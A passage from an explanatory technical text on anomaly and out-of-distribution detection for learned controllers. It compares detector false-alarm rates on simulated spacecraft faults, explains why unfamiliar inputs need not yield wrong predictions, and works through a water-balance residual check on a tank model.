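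For each fault, the table gives results for the detector that most reliably ranked faulty readings above normal ones. The false-alarm column shows the share of normal readings above a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. A detector that scored readings at random would have a false-alarm rate of about 95%. The last column uses thresholds set from normal flights alone, and a flight without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

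| Fault | False alarms | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings moved to a new range | 0.6% | 0 |
| All movements scaled up | 17.0% | 297 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 48.7% | 326 |
| Engine command stuck | 50.9% | 45 |
| Readings delayed | 84.6% | 323 |
| Movements scaled up only while the main engine fires | 87.6% | 334 |

The detectors did well when the readings looked abnormal and poorly when only the relation between readings and actions had changed. Delayed readings are real ones from a few moments earlier, so each looks normal. The last fault changes how the spacecraft responds to one control action, much like a change in a heater's gain, and the best-ranking detector raised no alarm before the flight ended.

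Even a 0.6% false-alarm rate can be a burden, because at one reading per minute it produces about nine false alarms a day. A rate of 17% produces about 245. Larger faults are easier to find. The false-alarm rate was 69.5% when the scaling increased each movement by 15%, and 17% when it more than doubled each movement. The results for small faults are therefore more relevant to an engineer worried about slow wear.

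Detectors that ranked faulty readings well did not always raise timely alarms. The detector that compared each step with predictions from a group of models ranked faulty readings best on average, but its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal flights, so it seldom raised an alarm. For scaled-up movements, a detector based on summaries of recent readings ranked almost as well and raised its first alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for the first detector. But the fastest detector on the main-engine fault ranked faulty readings slightly worse than chance, so its early alarms carried little information about the fault. Disagreement between models, the usual safeguard for controllers, had an average false-alarm rate of 64% across the nine faults.

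Mittag and colleagues also found that comparing readings after a fault with readings before it can inflate a detector's ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.90 on that comparison, but only 0.54 when the normal readings came from the same moment of a flight, because its output rose towards the end of a flight even when nothing was wrong. The same mistake is easy to make in a plant if all the normal data come from the start of a shift and all the faults from the end.

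These results cover one simulated task and one trained controller. Flights under the same controller resemble one another, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 separate systems would. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training ten controllers, refitting the detectors to each one's data, and counting each controller as a single observation. It also measures how often the chosen threshold raises alarms in normal operation.

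Published error rates also need care because two papers use the term "false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate" for different measures. Mittag and colleagues fix the share of faults caught at 95% and count false alarms. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, the detector correctly accepts 95% of familiar samples, and the rate is the share of unfamiliar samples that it wrongly accepts. A rate of 20% means frequent false alarms under the first definition and missed cases under the second.

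### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A model can still predict correctly when an input is unlike its training data. Yuan and colleagues built a test from simulated blocks of soft material with stiff shapes inside. The shapes were about 90 or 100 times as stiff as the soft material in the training data, and about 75 or 50 times as stiff in the test data. When a block is stretched, nearly all the deformation occurs in the soft material, so this difference in stiffness barely changes the energy stored in the block.

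If two springs connected end to end have stiffnesses of 1 and 100, their combined stiffness is 100/101, or 0.990. Halving the stiffer spring's stiffness to 50 lowers the combined stiffness to 50/51, or 0.980. A detector could easily flag the new spring, but a model that ignored the change would be wrong by only about 1%.

The reverse happens when a new control policy takes over. In the thermostat record without excitation, the heating power has a standard deviation of 0.75 kW, so an extra 1 kW is a familiar input. With that extra 1 kW, the fitted model predicts that the room will be 2 °C colder than its target. If an engineer adds 1 kW on a day with ordinary weather, the room becomes 2 °C warmer than the target, so the prediction is wrong by 4 °C.

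A detector that also received the weather would flag the new input, because the old controller added 1 kW only when the disturbance was −4 °C. But it would give the same alarm whether the model was the correct y = 2u + d or the false y = −2u, because its score depends on the records and the new input, not on the model's answer. Measures of the detector's accuracy don't show whether the model is correct either, since they measure only how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar samples.

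These detectors need representative normal records, but they need measured faults only if the engineer wants to know how many faults they miss. Before deployment, they can screen a planned schedule for combinations that have never occurred in the plant. During operation, they can switch the plant back to a simpler controller. After an incident, they can help show whether the plant had left the training regime. When the controller changes, the engineer will probably have to collect new normal records and reset the threshold, because a better controller may move the plant into safe but unfamiliar conditions.

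### A balance check during operation

A balance check does not depend on how familiar the input is. Take again the tank with a cross-section of 1.5 m² that receives 2.5 m³ of water per hour and releases 2.0 m³. Over six minutes, or 0.1 hours, its level must rise by

(2.5 − 2.0) × 0.1 / 1.5 = 0.033 m

A data-driven model predicts a rise of 0.12 m. The balance residual is

0.25 − 0.20 − 1.5 × 0.12 = −0.13 m³

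The prediction therefore requires 130 litres of water that did not come through the inlet. Dividing this volume by the cross-section gives a discrepancy of 0.087 m in the level. This exceeds the 0.017 m tolerance for sensor error, so the check raises an alarm.

The tolerance should be based on the instruments' measurement error. If each flow meter may be wrong by 2%, the two could together shift the expected level by 0.006 m in six minutes. Allowing another 0.011 m for error in the measured starting level gives a tolerance of 0.017 m. Basing the tolerance on the model's past errors would be risky, because it would then be too loose for a model that often predicts more water than the flows can account for.

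Small errors can still pass. A predicted rise of 0.045 m is 35% too large, but the discrepancy of 0.012 m is within the tolerance. Over an hour at the same flows, the level should rise by 0.333 m, and the same relative error would give a prediction of 0.45 m. The tolerance grows to 0.071 m because the meter errors add up, but the discrepancy grows to 0.117 m and triggers the alarm. The check cannot detect a relative error below 18% over any period, because the possible meter error is 0.09 m³/h and the net inflow is only 0.5 m³/h.

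The check can run on a forecast before a controller acts on it, provided the planned flows are known. A controller searching for the cheapest action can then reject any plan that relies on water the flows don't supply. The check does not test whether the planned flows would occur. If a model predicts both the flows and the level but has the valve's effect reversed, its water may balance exactly even though it predicts the wrong result for every valve movement. A response test would catch that fault.

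A balance is easy to check for a tank with two flow meters and a level sensor, because instruments measure every term. If a model has to estimate a missing term, such as evaporation from a river basin or heat lost through a room's walls, the errors in that estimate enter the residual, and a tolerance wide enough to cover them may hide the fault.

After an incident, the measured level helps to locate the cause. If it rose by 0.033 m, the rise matches the flow meters and the model was wrong. If it rose by 0.12 m, water may have entered by another route, or a flow meter may be faulty. The model may have learned that this meter reads low, as an LSTM can learn to correct for rain gauges. If the level did not change, the tank may be leaking or the level sensor may be stuck. None of these results shows whether someone caused the fault deliberately. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical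 Systems Security*, note that operators often cannot tell attacks from ordinary failures during an incident. To investigate later, they need the raw readings, the commands sent to the valves and the original forecasts, because rerunning a refitted model may not reproduce the error.
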